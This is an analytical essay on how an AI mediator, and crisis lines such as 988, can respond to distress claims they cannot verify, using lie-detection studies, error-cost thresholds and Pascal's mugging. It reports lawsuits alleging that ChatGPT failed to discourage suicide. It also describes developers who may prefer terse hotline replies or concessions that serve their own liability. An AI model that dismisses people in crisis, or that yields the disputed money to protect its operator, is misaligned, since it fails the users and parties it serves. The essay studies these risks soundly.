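# Claims of distress that an AI system cannot verify, and the unequal costs of getting them wrong

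## What an AI system can and cannot know about a distress claim

A distress claim is a person's statement that they are in crisis, at risk of self-harm or unable to cope, whether or not it is true. Doctors, crisis lines, courts and employers have long had to respond to such claims, often with no way to check them, and AI systems now receive them too. A system that disbelieves a person in real danger may contribute to a death, while believing someone who is in no danger seems to do little harm by comparison. For this reason, many people think a system should treat every claim as genuine. But if a distress claim also brings the person money or a better deal, people who are in no danger have a reason to make one. The strength of both arguments depends first on what the system can find out.

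Suppose a landlord and a former tenant disagree about a deposit of 2,000 dollars. The landlord wants to keep all of it to pay for damage. The tenant calls the damage ordinary wear and wants all of it back. They take the dispute to an online service that uses a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text) as a mediator. The mediator reads both sides' messages and suggests ways to settle. It has the lease and the photographs, and is about to propose that the landlord return 1,200 dollars. Then the tenant writes that losing the money would make them harm themselves.

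That message bears on the tenant's safety and perhaps on the money. A protective response is anything the mediator does for the tenant's safety, such as listening, asking whether they are in danger now, giving a crisis number, pausing the negotiation or calling for help. A substantive decision is anything the mediator decides, proposes or recommends on the matter in dispute, here the 1,200 dollars. If the tenant is in danger and the mediator keeps haggling as though they were bluffing, it has treated a true claim as false, which is a miss. If the tenant is fine and the mediator treats the claim as true, that is a false alarm. A false alarm is not necessarily a mistake, because the mediator may have had good reason to respond as it did.

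### AI mediators in practice

Mediators of this kind already exist, at least in the laboratory. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer thought the seller had sent the wrong one and wanted a refund, the seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, always played the buyer, because human buyers often stay too calm to need a mediator. Of the sellers, 55 had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The human mediators were novices from a crowd-work site. For the AI mediator, a small model rated from one to ten after every message whether to step in, and a larger model wrote the mediator's message if the score was above seven.

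The AI mediator calmed people down. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages, on a scale from zero to one, averaged 0.24 just before its interventions and 0.18 just after, while the other two groups showed no significant fall. The evidence on outcomes is weaker. When the two sides had different priorities, and so could trade concessions, joint gains were larger with AI mediation than with human mediation, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Talks collapsed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none, but chance could easily produce these differences.

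The AI mediator had a good deal of influence over the terms, which matters for the deposit case. It suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Hale and Gratch measured emotion by having another model score the messages. Its scores agreed moderately with human ratings for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). The experiment is therefore fair evidence that an AI mediator can reduce anger, but almost no evidence that it would notice despair. The mediator's instructions listed escalation, deadlock, misunderstanding, unreasonable demands and a direct request as reasons to step in, but did not mention a party who might be at risk.

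### Who might send the message

The tenant may be in danger and want help. They may be in danger and also want the money, perhaps because they were relying on the deposit to pay next month's rent. They may be in no danger and just want the money. Or they may be testing the system or role-playing.

A distress claim is strategic if the person makes it at least partly to obtain something other than help, and false if the person is not in distress. Some claims are both, but a strategic claim can also be true, as when a tenant who is in danger claims distress partly to get the deposit back.

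People do feign illness for gain. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* cites a study in which 34% of respondents admitted to it, often for complaints as minor as a headache or a fever, and gives rates from about 5% in clinical samples to more than 50% in forensic ones. Feigning a headache to get a day off work is very different from threatening self-harm, and none of these figures comes from online disputes. They show that the motive is common enough to take seriously, but not how often it prompts a message like the tenant's.

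Testers are easier to document because they publish their work. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), researchers gave participants a set of fictional clients and asked them to put each client's risk factors into words the client might use, send the result to a chatbot, and annotate its reply. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a language model played a teenage girl with suicidal thoughts and wrote to several deployed chatbots. The evaluators recorded that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for instance, recognised the risk. By the definitions above, those were false alarms, but they were also what one would want a chatbot to do. The sellers in the jersey experiment were also playing a part, on behalf of a shop that did not exist.

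### Why the text does not separate them

All of these people could type the same sentence. The mediator cannot see the person's face, check a medical history or ask a witness. Often it cannot rely on a stable identity either, since the account may be a day old or somebody else may be using it. A friend of the tenant could remember how last winter went, or ring the tenant's sister. Some AI systems can contact such a friend. In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature to ChatGPT called Trusted Contact, which alerts a person the user has chosen if the system detects a serious risk. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that it works only for users who set it up beforehand. A tenant who joined a mediation service last week over a carpet dispute has probably not done that.

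An AI system that sees only text is not much worse placed to spot a lie than a person in the room, because people are bad at spotting lies even when they can see and hear the speaker. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without special training or aids, whether strangers were lying. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of truths and fewer than half of lies. Judges who had only a written transcript did about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker. The main advantage a person in the room has is access to evidence outside the message.

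On the evidence so far, language models are no better than people at telling true statements from false ones when simply asked to judge. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models judged 700 statements of known truth or falsity, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, trial testimony and denials of cheating. The models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human rate. They also judged the statements using the principles of seven theories of deception. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the theories, while the share of statements accepted as true ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. The theories changed how readily the models believed a statement but did not make them better at detecting false ones. An operator who instructs the mediator to be sceptical of tenants in distress should therefore expect it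 to miss more real distress and accept fewer false claims, without getting better at telling the two apart.

Classifiers that researchers build to detect lies do better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, pooled 3,653 of them and found an accuracy of 74.4% on evenly balanced sets of truths and lies. That is better than guessing but still far from enough. A mediator that was right about 74.4% of true claims would dismiss roughly 26 of every 100 tenants who were in danger. The figure probably overstates the classifiers' accuracy, because accuracy fell by up to 4.7 percentage points, on average, when researchers tested a classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on, and only about one report in eight used statements whose truth anyone could verify. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical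 models.

Most of this research concerns reviews, past events and opinions, where a false statement at least contradicts some fact. Bond and DePaulo excluded judgments of people's emotions. The nearest thing to a test on feigned distress comes from *The Average Patient* (2026), which used answers that Boskovic and Giromini had collected from university students about 20 post-traumatic symptoms. Of these students, 69 had suffered a genuine injury. Another 39 were uninjured, and the researchers had told them that claiming an injury would earn them a tuition discount they were not entitled to, and that nobody would find out. *The Average Patient* tested whether a classifier could separate the feigners from genuinely injured students with the same total scores. The classifier scored 0.51 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The numbers were small, and the test used questionnaire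 answers rather than free text, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, the classifier could not distinguish the feigners' pattern of symptoms from the real one, even though they had no training in how to fake trauma.

Better models may pick up cues that these ones missed, and a mediator can ask further questions to get more evidence than one line provides. But if a frightened tenant and a bluffing tenant type the same words, no model, however good, can tell them apart from those words alone.

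### Denials are no easier to check

Suppose the mediator asks the tenant directly whether they are in danger, and the tenant answers that it was a figure of speech. That answer doesn't settle the matter, even though people seem to have less to gain by denying distress than by claiming it. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that had recorded whether people expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had expressed none when someone assessed them earlier. Outside psychiatric settings, where a tenant in a deposit dispute is most likely to be, the figure was 78%.

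Some of those people will have had no such thoughts at the time, and others hid them. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* cites a study of psychiatric inpatients in which 51.5% had withheld some information about suicidal thoughts on admission. *When the clinician becomes the manager* reviews research in which patients say they conceal such thoughts because they fear stigma, an overreaction from the clinician, and losing their freedom through a hospital stay. A tenant who takes the statement back as soon as the mediator sounds alarmed may have been bluffing, or may be worried about the consequences of an honest answer.

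Even if an AI system knew that a distress claim was true, it would know only the person's current state, not what would happen to them. In studies that followed people over time, McHugh and colleagues found that 1.7% of those who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of about nine years.

### How many people write such things

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people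 a week. NPR, using the same data in September 2026, put the number at more than a million.

These numbers are uncertain, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. One difficulty is that tests for rare events produce many false positives, which the company illustrated with medical tests. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, testing a million people will find 99 of the 100 who are ill and also flag 9,999 who are healthy. A detector that scans hundreds of millions of conversations for signs of suicidal intent has the same problem, and it can't catch much without producing some false positives. It also detects only what people write, so the 1.2 million includes any testers and role-players whose messages read like the real thing, and leaves out everyone who was in danger that week but wrote about something else.

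## Why unequal error costs favour acting on the claim

According to the argument for treating every distress claim as genuine, the mediator in the deposit dispute should act as if the tenant's claim is true. If the tenant is in danger and the mediator carries on bargaining, the tenant may die. A protective response to a false claim wastes only a few minutes, which is a much smaller harm.

The argument could hold even if nine in ten claims of distress were bluffs, which makes it attractive when the text alone hardly separates a bluff from a real emergency. But acting as if a claim is true could mean sending a crisis number, calling an ambulance or handing over 2,000 dollars. The argument covers only sending a crisis number, which does the least harm if the claim is false.

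### The smoke detector principle

The best-known version of this reasoning comes from evolutionary medicine. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) sets out to explain why the body so often defends itself against dangers that are not there. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire. Nesse argues that natural selection tuned panic, pain, vomiting and coughing in the same way. Suppose an animal hears a noise that a lion might have made. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal does best to flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Fleeing is therefore the better choice even at a noise just above this threshold, where about 99 out of 100 flights are unnecessary.

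The number of false alarms the rule produces depends on how well the cues separate danger from harmless noise. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse considers a case in which dangerous and harmless cues are equally common, a miss costs ten times as much as a response, and the average dangerous cue is two standard deviations stronger than the average harmless one. The best cut-off catches 98.6% of the dangers but also triggers a response to 57.9% of the harmless cues. If the two kinds of cue do not differ in strength, every cut-off catches the same share of both. A mediator that has only the tenant's words is close to that position, so it has to give any particular response either to everyone who writes such a message or to nobody.

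Unequal costs can also favour disbelief. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that evolution biased human judgment towards whichever error did our ancestors less harm. They predicted that women would be sceptical of men's romantic commitment, because believing a man who was feigning it could leave a woman raising a child alone, while doubting a sincere man might only mean he had to work harder to prove himself. In their first study, with 217 undergraduates, women rated men's tendency to avoid commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.96. That comparison cannot show which group was right, and the evolutionary explanation is open to dispute, but the argument from unequal costs does not depend on it. Where a speaker gains something valuable by being believed, and the listener or someone else loses by it, the reasoning that favours loud smoke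 detectors can favour doubt.

Acting on a claim also doesn't require believing it. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, describe a gamble with a 1% chance of winning 10,000 dollars and a 99% chance of losing one dollar. A person can sensibly take this bet while fully expecting to lose the dollar. *The subtleties of error management* adds that if the bias lies only in what people do, and not in what they believe, error management theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory, the standard account on which a rational agent weighs each outcome by its probability. The mediator can likewise think that the tenant is probably bluffing and send the crisis number anyway. The distinction matters because a belief carries over from one decision to the next. If the mediator has persuaded itself that the tenant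 is in danger, that belief will also affect how it handles the question of the money, whereas sending the number commits it to nothing else.

### A threshold for each response

The reasoning becomes more exact if each possible response has its own sum. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let B be the harm that the response averts if the claim is true, K its cost whether the claim is true or false, and F any extra cost if the claim is false. Acting on a true claim gains B − K, and acting on a false one loses K + F. On average, then, acting does more good than harm when

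p(B − K) > (1 − p)(K + F).

Multiplying this out leaves −pK on both sides. Cancelling it and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold probability:

p > (K + F) / (B + F).

When F is zero, this is K/B, which is Nesse's rule for the lion. The formula includes F because some responses hurt people who did not need them, as when police turn up at the door of someone who was in no danger.

B is easy to overstate. It is the harm that a response can be expected to avert, not the value of a life. It depends on how likely a person making a true claim is to come to serious harm and how likely the response is to prevent it. McHugh and colleagues found that few people who express suicidal thoughts go on to die by suicide. B includes only what the response adds to what the mediator is already doing.

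The table applies the rule to three things the mediator could do. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary.

| Response | B | K | F | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive message with a crisis number | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Emergency call-out | 1,000 | 50 | 150 | about 17% |
| Awarding the tenant the whole deposit | 20 | 100 | 0 | none |

For the supportive message, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, so the mediator should send it even if 99 out of 100 such claims are false. Changing the estimates is also unlikely to change this result. If the message averted only a tenth as much harm, the threshold would still be just 1%.

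The emergency call-out has a threshold of 200/1,150, or about 17%, but this depends heavily on how much special harm an unnecessary call-out does (F). The threshold would be 5% if there were no such harm (F = 0) and about 34% if there were three times as much as the table assumes (F = 450). On the table's figures, a mediator that puts the chance of real danger at 10% should not call yet, but it has good reason to ask whether the tenant is safe right now and whether anyone is with them. Asking does little harm, and the answers may raise the probability above the threshold.

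Awarding the deposit would take 800 dollars more from the landlord than the planned proposal, and the lease and photographs do not support taking it. This is the cost, K, of 100. The benefit, B, is only 20, assuming the money would add little to the tenant's safety beyond what a good conversation and a crisis number already provide. The threshold is therefore 100/20, or 500%, which no probability can reach. Even if the mediator could verify with certainty that the tenant was in danger, awarding the deposit would do more harm than good. This result depends on B being smaller than K, and B could be much larger if losing the money would leave the tenant homeless.

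An instruction to treat every claim as genuine sets p at 100% for every response. The mediator would then send the supportive message, which is right, but it would also make an emergency call-out for everyone who wrote such a message, including people with a one-in-fifty chance of being in danger. It would still have no reason to award the deposit. The argument from unequal costs justifies each response separately, on its own figures, so people who use it to defend concessions cannot rely on the strength of the case for giving the crisis number.

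Very rough estimates are enough to decide about the message and the deposit, because the threshold for the message is close to zero and the threshold for the deposit is too high to meet. The call-out is harder to decide, since reasonable people could put its threshold anywhere from 5% to 34%. In that case, there is some force to the objection that nobody knows these figures and that a mediator told to calculate will use the calculation to justify not helping. A larger problem is that the formula treats p as fixed, when a mediator known to act on distress claims may receive more false ones.

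### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm does almost no harm only if the protective response is decent. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* gives some reason to doubt that it is. For the study, 43 US therapists and trainees played fictional clients in July 2025 in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an openly published model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each client disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital, in an order that varied between clients. The participants assessed 829 replies for whether the model named the risk, showed empathy, urged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource such as a hotline, and invited the client to keep talking about the risk.

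Nearly all the replies showed empathy and urged the client to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource and only 14% invited the client to continue. Invitations became rarer as clients disclosed more. When the latest disclosure was past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% by the seventh turn, about a sixth of what it was on the first. The model became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on, so it was not simply losing track of it.

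The researchers suggest that a person in distress could take this as dismissal or abandonment. They did not measure that, since the people typing were therapists playing a part, and the rates may not hold for other models. But the suggestion is plausible, and it affects the calculation. A tenant who was only exaggerating may be irritated to get a hotline number instead of an answer about the carpet. A tenant in real danger loses more, because they have told someone and the conversation has ended. If a scripted reply averts 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, and causes 5 instead of 1, its threshold rises from 0.1% to 5%. That is still low, and a poor reply may well be better than none. But if the claim has a 10% chance of being true, the good reply is worth 99 units on average and the poor one only 5. The mediator's operator would gain far more by improving the reply than by trying to work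 out who deserves one.

Small costs also add up when a system incurs them often. Nesse's example is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will use a given hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000, and Nesse suspects that over the decades communities have lost more from the missing parking than they have gained from the ban. The formula allows for this, provided that nobody rounds K down to zero because it looks small. A mediation service that stopped every negotiation in which someone wrote "this is killing me" would waste a lot of people's time by treating a figure of speech as a claim of distress.

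### People who make no claim

A mediator that waits for a distress claim will miss people who never make one. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) followed 92,643 adults screened by emergency department staff with a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Eleven of them died by suicide within a month. The screening had flagged two of the eleven, a sensitivity of 0.18, though with so few deaths the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.41. It did better at predicting return visits for self-harm within a month, flagging 53% of them.

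The same figures allow a rough comparison between people who disclosed suicidal thoughts and people who did not. Across all patients, the risk of suicide within a month was about 0.012%. The screener wrongly flagged about 1% of those who did not die by suicide, or some 930 people. The risk among everyone it flagged was therefore roughly 0.2%, about eighteen times the average. Among those it did not flag, the risk was about 0.010%, only slightly below the average.

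These are probabilities of death within a month, not p, the probability that a claim of distress is true. Someone in real distress may be in no danger of dying and still benefit from a kind reply. But the figures do show that the case for responding to a claim doesn't justify assuming that someone who makes no claim is safe. The landlord has written nothing about their own state of mind, and the mediator can infer hardly anything from that silence. Showing a crisis number to every user, whatever they have written, would reach some of the people who say nothing, with almost no downside.

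The study also found that hospital admission or psychiatric treatment in the emergency department did not reduce the risk of suicide. This is weak evidence about treatment, because doctors admit the patients who worry them most and there were only eleven deaths to compare. It is still a reason not to assume that a more drastic response averts more harm, and the table's B of 1,000 for the call-out may be too high.

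### When the stakes have no limit

Nesse calls the smoke detector principle "a biological version of Pascal's Wager", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison points to a weakness, because the threshold falls as B rises and reaches zero if B is infinite. People who insist that no sum of money can weigh against a life have in effect made B infinite. The mediator would then have to award the deposit, or double the deposit if the tenant asked for it, on even the slightest chance that doing so would save the tenant.

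Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magical powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the doubt. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom rewrote the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a reward. The mugger can always offer a reward large enough to make up for Pascal's doubt that he will keep his word, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

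Philosophers have offered several solutions. One is to cap how much any outcome can count, so that bigger threats eventually stop adding weight. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability should shrink as the stakes grow, because very few people can ever decide the fate of so many others. Some would ignore probabilities below a tiny cut-off, though it is hard to say where the cut-off should be or why a risk just below it should count for nothing. Paying might also cause the disaster, and with a story this strange there may be no more reason to expect that paying would prevent it than that it would cause it.

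The mediator does not have to settle that debate, because only one life is at stake and the chance that the tenant's claim is true is far higher than one in a trillion. Hanson's suggestion and the tiny cut-off therefore do not help here. The mediator can rely instead on B being finite. Societies put a limit on B whenever they set a speed limit above walking pace or give a hospital a budget. An infinite B would also be useless for deciding, because the landlord could send the same message, and the mediator would then have an infinitely strong reason to give the deposit to each of them.

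### Whose costs count

B, K and F have so far covered everyone's gains and losses, but the company that writes the mediator's instructions may care more about its own. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, and that the alleged harms include promoting, assisting with or failing to discourage suicide. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco the same day. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates. Florida had already sued in June. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led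 lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida's complaint cites the suicide of a 16-year-old after extensive conversations with ChatGPT, and claims both negligence and strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

These are allegations, and the accounts given here report no court ruling on them. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) noted that all of the allegations may date from before August, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. Even so, the suits suggest which errors a developer has most reason to fear. Bernard and Hendrix list harms ranging from delusions to bad tax advice, but they do not list any case in which ChatGPT wrongly took someone to be suicidal.

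Fear of lawsuits will not necessarily produce better support. Nesse observes that doctors may protect themselves from a rare but devastating lawsuit by ordering more tests than are good for the patient. A developer might likewise decide that the safest reply is a brief one that gives a hotline number and ends the conversation. The states' complaints could add to the pressure to do this, since they also object to ChatGPT imitating human emotion to make users dependent. Such a reply would be easy to defend in court, but the therapists' evaluation suggests it might leave the person feeling dismissed.

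Under the formula, the threshold can fall sharply if a developer considers only its own interest. If the mediator calls an ambulance that nobody needs, the public pays for it and the tenant is frightened, so the developer's own K might be 5 and its F zero. With B still at 1,000, the threshold for a call-out drops from 17% to 0.5%. The deposit decision changes even more. When the landlord's loss counts, no probability is high enough to justify giving the tenant the money. But the landlord bears nearly all of that loss, so the developer's own K might be only 1. With B still at 20, the developer would come out ahead by giving the tenant the money whenever the claim is more than 5% likely to be true.

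## How crisis lines treat callers they cannot check

Crisis lines listen to almost everyone, but what they do beyond listening depends on what the caller tells them. Like an AI system, a counsellor on the telephone cannot check a caller's story, and crisis lines have decades of experience with calls in which a mistake could lead to a death. People who think an AI system should believe every distress claim sometimes cite them for this reason. If crisis lines did treat every claim as genuine, an AI system would need a good reason to do otherwise.

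The best-documented example is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national line, which people can reach by phone, text or online chat. More than 200 independent local centres answer the calls, and the non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health runs the network with federal money. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 23.3 million contacts since the three-digit number opened in July 2022.

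### What a 988 counsellor does

Every centre must follow the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), which the Lifeline last revised in June 2024. The next review was due in May 2026, but the Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still listed the 2024 version in late November.

Counsellors at the 988 Lifeline must ask everyone about suicide, whatever the person called about. The service's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024) requires them to ask whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can use their own words but should ask within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text conversation.

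Crisis lines have good reason to ask callers whether they are thinking of suicide. *Suicide Calls Guidance* (Momtazian and McCarthy, 2024), a review for student listening services, cites a monitoring study in which about three-quarters of callers to a suicide line did not raise the subject themselves. Counsellors asked roughly a third of those callers, and more than half of those asked said they were thinking of suicide. Asking also seems to do little harm. Samaritans, a British line, asks on every call. In a survey of its callers, 41% did not remember being asked, and 6.4% of those who did felt negative about it.

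If the caller says yes to the first question, the counsellor carries out a safety assessment covering the caller's desire to die, their intent, their capability and whatever might hold them back. If the caller says yes to the second, the counsellor finds out whether an attempt is in progress. A caller is at "imminent risk" if the counsellor believes, from the information gathered, that without urgent action the caller is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon.

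Counsellors must start with the least invasive step that could keep the person safe, such as agreeing a safety plan, involving a relative or sending a mobile crisis team (mental health workers who visit people at home). They send emergency services without the person's consent only as a last resort, when a suicide attempt is in progress or when someone at imminent risk can't or won't do anything to keep themselves safe. A supervisor must be available for advice at all hours and must review every emergency call-out, ideally within 72 hours.

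This procedure never requires the counsellor to decide whether the caller is honest. The assessment sorts callers by how urgent the danger seems, mostly from their own answers, so someone who lied consistently could probably get an ambulance. A claim of distress alone leads only to a conversation and more questions, and the answers determine what follows. This is close to having a separate threshold probability for each response, although the Lifeline does not put numbers on them.

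*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) gives figures from centres that reported their data to Vibrant between late 2019 and 2023. They answered 1,968,317 calls and sent emergency services on 2.0% of them. Counsellors judged the person to be at imminent risk in 66,209 calls, or 3.4%. Centres sent emergency services with the person's agreement in 25.3% of these imminent-risk calls and without it in 24.8%. In another 8.4%, responders went out but could not find the person. Centres sent no emergency services in the remaining four in ten or so. Involuntary call-outs therefore made up about 0.8% of all calls. These figures are rough, because centres recorded events differently and the number reporting fell from 92 to 20.

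Counsellors also differ in when they think a call-out is necessary. In a 2007 sample of four centres, the share of calls that led to one ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Some centres may have had more callers in acute danger, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that one centre might send an ambulance to a caller whom another would only talk to. Counsellors also sometimes fail to send help that is needed. Drapeau describes a study from 2003 and 2004 in which researchers listened to calls at several US centres and identified 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six of them. In eight, the callers changed their minds, but in ten the counsellors did not try to start a rescue. The Lifeline wrote its first rules on imminent risk in response to these findings.

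### Pranks, abuse and false reports

*Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (988 Lifeline, 2020, updated February 2024) covers people who contact the service as a joke, to abuse staff or for sexual gratification. It recommends patience with pranks because the caller may be testing the service before trusting it with a real problem, and may need real help later.

When a caller is giggling and obviously making the story up, a 988 counsellor stays friendly, explains the harm that joke calls do, and ends the call with an invitation to come back if they ever need help. If a plausible story has inconsistencies, the counsellor gently points them out and lets the caller explain. If the explanations make no sense, the counsellor says so openly, asks what really prompted the contact, and ends the call if no need for support emerges.

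A counsellor who mistakes a real crisis for a prank has made a dangerous error, but the caller can ring again because the Lifeline does not let any centre block or ban anyone. The closest a centre can come to a ban is sending someone's calls to a recording that tells them to dial 911 in an emergency. It may do this if the caller remains abusive after everything else has failed and a counsellor has assessed them as not at risk.

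More suspicion is appropriate when a call could be "swatting", where someone reports a false emergency to get armed police sent to another person's address. The hoaxer might pose as a worried friend and ask the crisis line to call the police. The counsellor should treat the report as real, stay alert for signs of a prank, and try to get the caller to dial 911 directly. If the caller refuses, the counsellor should consider whether the caller's reasons make sense, and consult a supervisor if in doubt. This extra checking is easy to defend because the person a false report would hurt is not on the line to contradict it.

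### People who call every day

Lines also limit callers whose distress nobody doubts, because counsellors' time is scarce. Lifeline Australia, the country's largest helpline, received 884,000 crisis calls in 2014 and answered 83% of them. *Frequent callers to telephone helplines* (Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) analysed 411,725 of its calls from an earlier period of about 18 months. Frequent callers, defined as people who rang at a rate of 20 or more calls a month, were fewer than 3% of callers but made 60% of the calls. Calls are less concentrated in the United States. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara, 2024) reports that 185 people each rang the national line at least 30 times in October 2020. They made 11,255 calls, or about two a day each, which was 7% of all the calls the line received.

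Mishara lists staff worries about frequent callers, including that they are manipulative or bored and may not be in a suicidal crisis. Pirkis and colleagues found that frequent callers were "by no means" just time wasters, since they had major mental and physical health problems and were often in crisis. Zeng's *Literature Review on Frequent Callers* (2025) reports that counsellors at Lifeline Australia had recorded suicide as a safety issue for 75.4% of them. That figure may be high partly because these callers had rung 95 times on average, so each had many more chances to be flagged than someone who rang once. In a small survey by Pirkis and colleagues, 86% of 69 frequent callers said they had rung because they regularly let Lifeline know how they were feeling, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis, so some must have given both reasons.

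Pirkis and colleagues also concluded that the service was encouraging frequent calling by offering unlimited anonymous calls. They proposed offering frequent callers a dedicated counsellor and agreed calling times. In earlier trials, limiting calls or assigning one counsellor seemed to reduce the number or length of calls and, less clearly, suicidality, but the research was mostly old and the samples often small. In *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers*, Mishara, Côté and Dargis found conflicting recommendations in the literature, with some favouring strict limits on calls and others favouring answering whenever someone is free. Zeng notes that critics oppose strict limits because many of these callers are seriously ill and may be at risk of suicide.

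LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a practice guide for crisis services worldwide, rejects punitive refusals of service and advises centres to respond to the pattern of calls without judging the caller's motives. Counsellors should still check the caller's safety every time. Because a centre can count calls, it can limit them fairly without guessing who is sincere.

Nightlines, overnight listening services run by students, show how a limit can give people a reason to claim distress. The Nightline Association's *Misuse of Service Policy* (2024), a template for local services, defines a repeat caller as someone who rings more than three times a week over four weeks. The local service may limit how long a repeat caller can talk each night, but if the caller mentions suicide, volunteers must stay on the line until the caller hangs up. This gives a lonely student who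 is near the end of their time a reason to mention suicide.

Nightline Association's *Suicide Policy and Procedure*, another of its templates, lifts the cap for repeat callers only if they have taken steps to end their life. This gives students less reason to exaggerate, but a volunteer might have to end a call with someone who is having suicidal thoughts. Letting a student who exaggerates talk for longer is clearly the better mistake to risk, because the student gains only more conversation and may well need it if they would lie to get it.

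### Help that the caller has refused

Crisis lines' most disputed practice is sending police or an ambulance to someone who has not agreed to it. Mad in America, an online magazine critical of psychiatry, has collected callers' accounts of this. Emily Wu Truong, a mental health advocate in California, called 988 in distress near the anniversary of her father's death. She says she was not actively suicidal. Paramedics arrived while she was still talking, and she spent two days in a psychiatric hospital and came home with $4,500 in medical bills. A law student who called for help with flashbacks was told that police would come to her home unless she went to a psychiatric facility, so she drove herself there. In an earlier Mad in America report, a military veteran said police escorted him out of the aircraft hangar where he worked, after a call he had believed was anonymous. He said he could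 no longer trust the line.

These accounts show how much harm an unnecessary call-out can do, but not how often such call-outs happen. Mad in America cites a national survey of 3.5 million contacts in 2022, in which 3.6% led to a police visit, 1.9% to an ambulance and 2.3% to a transfer to 911. It adds these to get 7.8%, nearly four times the Lifeline's figure. The comparison is unfair because about half the contacts went to centres that do not handle 988 calls or that also answer other lines, and a transfer to 911 doesn't always lead to a visit.

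Many people who ring a crisis line are not suicidal, so a rate across all calls understates the chance of an intervention for those who are. By Mad in America's reading of the published data, 15.1% of callers to New Mexico's main centre in 2023 who mainly wanted to talk about suicidal feelings had an intervention that seemed to involve pressure or coercion.

Federal officials have told Mad in America that most interventions have the caller's consent. Drapeau's figures show only a slim majority, with 16,779 voluntary call-outs and 16,402 involuntary ones, and some of the callers counted as voluntary may have consented the way the law student did. The Lifeline's own guide counts agreement as voluntary only if there was no coercion. Mobile crisis teams are a gentler alternative, but Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) points out that they may arrive with police or call them later.

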